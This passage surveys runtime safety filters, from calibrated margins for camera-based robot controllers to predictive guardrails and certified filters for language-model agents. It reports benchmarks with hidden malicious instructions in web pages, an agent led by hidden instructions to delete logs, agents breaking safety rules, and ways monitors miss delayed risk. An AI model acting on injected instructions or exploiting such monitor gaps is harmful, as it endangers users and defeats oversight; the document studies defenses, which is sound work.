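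Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use this rule in a robust predictive controller that plans from camera images. Their encoder compresses each image into a few numbers (12 in two of their three safety tests), and the latent state s also includes the latest change in these numbers. A learned model predicts the next latent state, with an error e. The method assumes that e lies in an ellipsoid:

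eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q

The matrix Σ describes the directions in which the model tends to be wrong, and calibration sets the size q. For a plan of T steps with a total error level of δ, each step has an error level of δ/T.

The planner then calculates how far these errors could push the system from its planned path. It does so with system level synthesis, a method that optimises the path together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. If ζ(k) is the planned latent state, the actual one is

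s(k) = ζ(k) + Φ(k,0) w(0) + … + Φ(k,k−1) w(k−1), with every ‖w(j)‖ ≤ 1

The matrix Φ(k,j) describes what remains at step k of an error made at step j, after feedback. The possible values of s(k) form a tube around the plan. As with the forecast errors calculated earlier, feedback that shrinks each deviation keeps the tube from growing without limit.

This method is constraint tightening with an error set that comes from recordings. The whole tube has to stay on the safe side of a learned constraint classifier, which the researchers calibrate separately on images of violations. It also has to stay in a region that contains most of the calibration data.

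The theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones and that the planner's linear approximation is accurate enough. T was only 5 or 10 steps in the experiments. The controller replans at every step, but the theorem covers only one plan and does not establish recursive feasibility. Mistakes by the constraint classifier can also cause failures, and the classifier has its own error level.

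Nath and colleagues tested the controller in three simulated tasks with 35 combinations of start and goal each. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to move a cube while staying below 9 cm, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. These are the shares of runs without a violation:

| Task | Calibrated margins | Same planner without margins | Latent safety filter |
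|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The margins made a large difference in two tasks and increased computing time by less than a tenth. The researchers used their own implementation of Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter, which may explain its poor results. They also moved a real rope, but without safety constraints.

The guarantee does not explain the perfect result for the rope. The researchers set the error level for that task at 40%, so the theorem can guarantee no better than a 60% chance that the system stays in its tube during one ten-step plan. The margins evidently worked better than the theorem guarantees.

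### Whole recordings instead of single steps

The theorem of Nath and colleagues assumes that individual steps are exchangeable, which is doubtful for steps from the same recording. For example, if the robot's gripper is slippery, the model will be wrong at many steps in a row. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore calibrates on whole recordings. Each recording's score is its largest error at any step, so the threshold covers every step of a new run with the chosen probability, if that run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Limiting the chance of exceeding the threshold to 1% requires at least 99 recordings, however many steps each contains.

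The LUCID filter uses the threshold to define which next latents are plausible, and excludes latents that look unlike the training data. It then evaluates an action by its worst plausible outcome, whereas an ordinary latent safety filter takes the average. In a test with a simulated car that randomly steered in the opposite direction to its command, the ordinary filter failed in 11.4% of 1,000 runs and LUCID in 3.8%. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

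The calibration guarantees only that the plausible set contains what happens next. A neural network searches this set for the worst outcome and may not find it, so the calibration does not guarantee the robot's safety.

### How a filter changes its own data

Even whole recordings may stop being representative once the filter starts to intervene. Suppose 98% of the recorded hazards are hard acceleration towards a wall and 2% are slow creeping, which the filter cannot detect, so it misses 2% of the recorded hazards. Once the filter is running, it blocks the acceleration, and the car spends much more time close to the wall. If half of the hazardous proposals there are creeping, the filter misses half of them, although neither the filter nor the policy has changed. A policy that reacts to being overruled can shift the proportions further.

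The theorem of Cao and Bansal has this weakness if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. Recording new data with the filter running helps, but the new data lead to a new threshold, which changes when the filter intervenes and therefore the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Its solution is to widen the margin at each update:

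new margin = threshold calibrated under the old policy + M

where M limits how much the update can change the errors. If the calibrated threshold is 30 cm and the update can change any error by at most 10 cm, the new margin is 40 cm.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same idea for control barrier functions. To calculate M, it assumes a known limit on how much the score can change when one policy replaces another from the same starting state. That limit depends on how the system responds to inputs it has not yet received, which is the kind of knowledge calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

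Another approach gives more weight to recorded cases that the new policy makes more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) covers these methods and notes that the weights are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions. Weighting also cannot help with situations that never occurred under the old policy, because there is no recorded case to weight. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists further methods, including one that recalibrates repeatedly until the data stabilize. That method requires a condition that ensures convergence, and it does not guarantee the chosen error level after each update.

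### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether and corrects the threshold after each error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies it to a latent safety filter. At each step, the filter predicts the safety value of the proposed action. After the next observation, it calculates an updated value and records by how much the prediction was too optimistic. It subtracts a margin from later predictions, chosen so that a share α(t) of the recorded errors exceed it. The filter then updates this share:

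α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The experiments used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each error above the margin lowers α(t) by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each error within it raises α(t) by 0.01. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the margin in one step out of five.

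This mechanism works for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. After T steps, the share of errors above the margin differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

With the settings above, this is 17/T, so the share can be as high as 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000. For the first 21 steps, the theorem does not rule out an error at every step.

In tests, the adaptive filter did better than one with a fixed threshold. These are the average numbers of steps per run at which the safety value was too low:

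| Simulation | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same conditions as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random changes in speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Car among fixed and movable obstacles | 287 | 140 | 36 |

The first two rows come from runs of about 600 steps and the last from runs of 1,000. In the last simulation, the car reached about six goals per run without a filter and about one with either filter.

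Both the theorem and these counts use the learned safety value rather than actual collisions, so the theorem offers no protection when that value is consistently wrong, as on Cao and Bansal's slippery floor.

A long-run average is also poorly suited to failures that cannot be undone. Even if the safety values were correct, a 1% error rate would allow the filter to be wrong at ten of 1,000 steps. If those ten steps came in a row and the filter made ten decisions per second, a car moving at 10 m/s would travel 10 m before the filter was right again.

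## Do predictive filters make language-model agents safer?

Predictive filters can make language-model agents safer, but so far the gains are uneven, and the agents often do worse at their tasks. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with a filter that blocked actions predicted to be risky. All four followed the rules more closely on digital tasks, but only one became clearly safer on household tasks.

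A language-model agent acts through tools, for example by reading a web page or a list of files, writing a command and reading the result. Developers call a filter around such an agent a guardrail. Most guardrails classify each proposed action and block those that look harmful, whereas a predictive guardrail also estimates the action's consequences.

### An agent as a partially observed system

*From Refusal to Recovery* describes a language-model agent in the same terms as a robot:

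- The state s is the true condition of the world, including facts the agent never reads, such as how much risk the user is willing to take.
- The observation is text, for example the contents of a web page.
- The latent z is the language model's internal representation of the last H observations and the actions between them. H can be as large as the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once.
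- The failure margin ℓ(s) is the distance to the failure set. For a shopping assistant with a budget of $50, it is 50 minus the cost of the cart.
- The fallback is a policy that keeps the agent as far from failure as possible.

The value function has nearly the same form as in the latent safety filters for robots:

V(z) = max over all actions of min{ℓ(s′), average of V(z′)}

Here s′ and z′ are the next state and latent. The filter passes a proposed action if the term in braces is positive for that action. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's action.

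Suppose a cart contains five items at $20 and five at $8, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. If it removes the $20 items, the cart costs $40. If it starts by removing an $8 item, the cheapest cart it can still reach costs $52. That first removal looks harmless because it lowers the total, but it makes failure unavoidable if the budget is below $52.

The formalism decodes each latent to a single world state. According to a footnote, several states may fit a latent, and all of them would then have to be safe. Suppose the page shows a total of $46, and the shop will add a delivery charge of either $3 or $9 at checkout. A filter with a single estimate of $49 would accept the cart, while the stricter rule would reject it. The experiments did not include such cases, because the text always gave the car's exact position or the cart's exact total.

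### Training the filter

The filter is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers trained further by trial and error in simulators. Such a model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Training turned these scores into safety values. After each action, the simulator supplied the true failure margin, and training moved the action's score towards

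(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), highest score at the next step}, with γ = 0.99

A positive score means the fallback should be able to avoid failure. The filter could choose only from tokens that were likely under the original model, because this kind of training otherwise tends to produce gibberish.

The same filter works with different agents because it needs no access to their internals. But it needs a simulator that reliably reports failures, which many software tasks lack. The researchers offer no formal guarantee.

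### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. A text gave its position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles, and the model chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. In this comparison, each policy drove by itself:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
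| Small model trained to copy that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The filter's fallback | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The fallback learned to drive almost as well from text as the first policy did from the true state. The fourth row shows how much worse the results are when a language model's assessment of each action replaces simulated outcomes. The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

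The filter's monitor was weaker than its fallback. The monitor approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback then failed. Even so, agents based on three Llama models reached the goal more often with this filter than with any other guardrail tested.

The shopping test had only eight starting carts. The filter kept seven within the $50 budget, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without that training.

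In the third test, the filter advised a driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 45% to 64%. With a driver who did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%. However, the filter's instructions included the correct steering direction and explained how this driver would react. The filter therefore did not have to infer the driver's disposition, and the test mainly showed that it could phrase advice persuasively.

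### When refusing to act is not safe

The researchers also trained a conventional guardrail, which predicted whether the next action would cause an immediate crash and stopped the simulation if so. It had the lowest failure rate, because the car cannot crash once the simulation stops, but its agents reached the goal no more often than unfiltered ones. On a real road, blocking a steering action would not stop a car travelling at 10 m/s, so the car could still crash.

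The researchers also tried this guardrail with a better fallback, the policy from the second row of the table, which drove well when it controlled the car throughout. The success rate hardly improved, because the guardrail checked only one action ahead and often switched to the fallback too late. In ordinary predictive filters, a terminal set prevents this failure.

### Asking a language model for the consequences

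*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach for agents that operate a computer. It uses a general-purpose language model to forecast what a proposed action will do. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break.

Before each action, the forecasting model receives the current screen as text, the task, the agent's plan, the last seven steps and a list of safety policies. It then predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It does not simulate later steps one by one, because the researchers consider such long forecasts unreliable. Finally, it lists any policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and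 its plan.

The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the forecasting model. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks that tempt or trick the agent into unsafe behavior, and WASP hides malicious instructions in web pages. HarmonyGuard is a guardrail that judges only the current action:

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
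|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, although it nearly doubled token use on OS-Harm and tripled the average delay. But these results are weak evidence that SafePred can foresee delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks without SafePred and in all 44 with it. The paper lists a 35% completion rate for these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100. Its other totals imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly measure immediate violations.

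SafePred did much worse in a later comparison. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on SafetyDrift, a set of recorded runs in which risk builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. SafePred raised an alarm in 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones, so its alarms didn't help distinguish the two. Each check took 7.7 seconds.

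DreamGuard works more like a latent safety filter. A recurrent network keeps a compact summary of the run, predicts how a proposed action will change that summary, and calculates one score for immediate danger and another for accumulating risk. DreamGuard caught 96% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 4% of the safe ones, and each check took 0.03 seconds. Part of its advantage comes from training on other runs from SafetyDrift.

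The researchers calibrated DreamGuard's thresholds on safe runs, using the highest score from each run. This limits false alarms, whereas calibrating on recorded hazards limits missed failures. Neither limit is guaranteed to hold on different data. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. It can stop an action or put it on hold, but it cannot suggest a safe replacement.

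### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of blocking an action. They compare three conditions:

- Without forecasts, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With forecasts as advice, the agent can request a forecast and decide what to do with it.
- With forecasts as a gate, the filter blocks actions whose forecast is too risky, and the agent has to propose something else.

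The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, which has rules about the tools and files an agent may use and the information it may share. The household tasks come from IS-Bench. Each agent used its own underlying model to make the forecasts. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each rule violation, while the completion score gives partial credit. "Safe success" is the share of runs that confirmed both task success and safety. Each cell gives the results without forecasts, with advice and with a gate:

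| Agent | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

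On digital tasks, the gate raised every agent's safety score by 3 to 10 points. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose by 5.8 points, but its completion score fell by 4.7 points. On household tasks, Gemini became safer, but GLM's safe success fell by 7 points.

Some of these differences may be chance. Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 76.8 in this comparison but 77.4 and 78.8 in two others, so changes of about two points mean little. Judging from its percentages, GLM had around 150 runs per condition on the household tasks, too few to rule out chance as the cause of its decline. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success on the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, but the content of the forecasts cannot explain the difference because the model never requested one.

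The gate also increased average token use per task. On digital tasks, it rose from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3. On household tasks, it roughly tripled.

Advisory forecasts did little to improve safety, even when agents requested them. On digital tasks, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the reported rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%.

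Using the same model for the agent and its forecasts could give both the same blind spots, since Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and training data can make components fail together. However, using a different model for the forecasts brought no clear improvement. The gate raised the safety score of Qwen's agent by 3 to 4 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the forecasts, compared with 8 points when Qwen made its own.

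### Can the models foresee later risks?

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular action later in the run would break a safety rule. The models were the four above plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen-AgentWorld, which is trained to simulate agent environments. The action was either the next one or a later one, up to the sixth on digital tasks and the third on household tasks.

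Several models flagged far fewer of the risky actions when asked about actions beyond the next one, though some partly recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall (the share of risky actions it flagged) stayed comparatively stable on digital tasks.

As with the wax images, overall accuracy could hide these misses when most actions were safe.

The decline with distance may come from errors in predicting what an action does or in predicting which action the agent will take. The second kind of error would not arise in a filter that, like Bastani's, predicts the outcome of one proposed action followed by a fallback.

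### Corrupted and verified forecasts

Zhao and colleagues then changed the forecasts that the gate used. In one condition, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text but kept the verdict of "risky" or "not risky". In another, they reversed the verdict as well. In a third, they ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment, called a sandbox, and reported what actually happened. These are the safety and completion scores on the digital tasks:

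| Information used by the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed forecasts produced the highest safety scores. The gate then blocked actions that the model had predicted to be safe, so the agents did very little and had few chances to break a rule. A safety score is therefore misleading without a measure of how much work the agents did.

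With irrelevant explanations, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, but completion fell to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains do not depend on agents using the forecasts' content. However, the gate still had the original verdict, so this test shows only that blocking can work without a useful explanation. A useful explanation seems to help the agent find another way to complete the task. Gemini did worse on both measures without one.

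Sandbox results helped Gemini but not the other two agents, and none of the three scored 100. The sandbox tested one action at a time, using only the safety checks available there, so even a perfect result would not show that the agent still had a safe way to continue.

In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, without checking whether that was possible. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecasting model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the action through even though the strip was still live.

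### A filter with a proof

A guarantee for software agents is possible if engineers can describe the relevant part of the state with a short list of facts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses facts such as "the agent has permission to write" and "an irreversible call has taken place". Its filter estimates from logs how often each type of action leads from one combination of facts to another.

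Let V_k(s) be the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after the agent has halted. Elsewhere,

V_k(s) = max of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

The maximum covers every action that the filter allows and all outcome probabilities q that are compatible with the logs. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the logs contain enough outcomes for an action, the total difference between q and the observed frequencies can be at most

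β = √((2/n) · ln((2^K − 2)R/δ))

Here n is the number of logged outcomes used, K the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations of state and action, and δ the chance that the bounds fail. With n = 4,000, K = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%, β is 0.064, so each probability may be up to 3.2 percentage points higher or lower than its observed frequency. If an action has too few logged outcomes, the filter assumes the worst outcome the engineer listed as possible.

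For a task of T steps, the filter removes actions until V_T at the starting state is below a chosen limit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, this limit then holds for every agent whose actions pass through the filter, including an adversary.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Once the listed facts and the action are known, earlier events do not change the probabilities of what happens next.
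- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent acts.
- The engineer's list includes every possible outcome of each action.
- Halting and handing over to a person is always possible and always safe.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at two randomness settings. Without the filter, between 0% and 85% of runs were unsafe. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The largest model received hidden instructions to delete logs in 39 of its 150 runs, and without the filter it caused harm in 31 of them. The filter blocked all 39 deletions, and the model completed as many tasks as it had without the filter. One smaller model completed more tasks with the filter, because a blocked action led it to obtain a confirmation it had skipped.

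The logs contained no harmful runs. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact therefore calculated a risk of zero, but an adversary behind that filter always caused harm.

Hidden state weakens the guarantee quickly. If outcome probabilities can differ by up to η in total between histories that look identical to the filter, the limit on risk can rise by Tη/2 over T steps. For a ten-step task and η = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, twice the 5% limit in the file-system test. When the researchers removed the confirmation record from the filter's list of facts, a statistical test detected the omission in four of seven cases. They stress that passing such a test does not prove the list is complete.

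### A file change and a payment

An agent may be unable to see other users, data on a server, or effects that appear weeks later. Suppose an agent has to correct a supplier's bank details in a shared file and then pay the supplier.

The file has a version history, so the agent could fall back on restoring the previous version. The terminal set would then contain the states in which the agent can still undo every change. But a colleague may have edited the file in the meantime, and restoring it could delete their work. An automatic process may also have already read the wrong details and paid the wrong account. The fallback is much more reliable if the agent edits a private copy and a person approves it before anyone else can use it.

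The agent has a fallback only until it sends a payment. After that, it can ask for the money back but cannot make the recipient return it. The filter therefore has to check the account and the amount before the agent sends the payment.

This also suggests a way to handle delayed effects. Baheri and Wei treat the irreversible call itself as the failure, so the filter does not have to forecast harm that may follow months later. However, an engineer has to recognise in advance which calls are irreversible, and few would have included the change to the Python installation.

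A bounded disturbance is harder to define for software than for a robot. An engineer can estimate the strongest gust a drone will meet. But suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier, and the request times out. Either the bank made the payment and its reply got lost, or it never received the request. No small safety margin covers both cases. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may receive nothing.

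The engineer can instead list the possible outcomes, as in the shields for finite systems. Like the robot in one of two identical rooms, the agent then needs more information or an action that is safe in both cases. It could look up the payment's status or, if the bank uses identification numbers to ignore duplicates, repeat the request with the same number.

Halting is usually a safe fallback before the payment, although the supplier may have to wait. Halting in the middle of a task is not always safe. An agent that halts after deleting the old customer records but before uploading the new ones leaves the company with neither. The filter can keep halting safe by blocking the deletion until the new records are uploaded.
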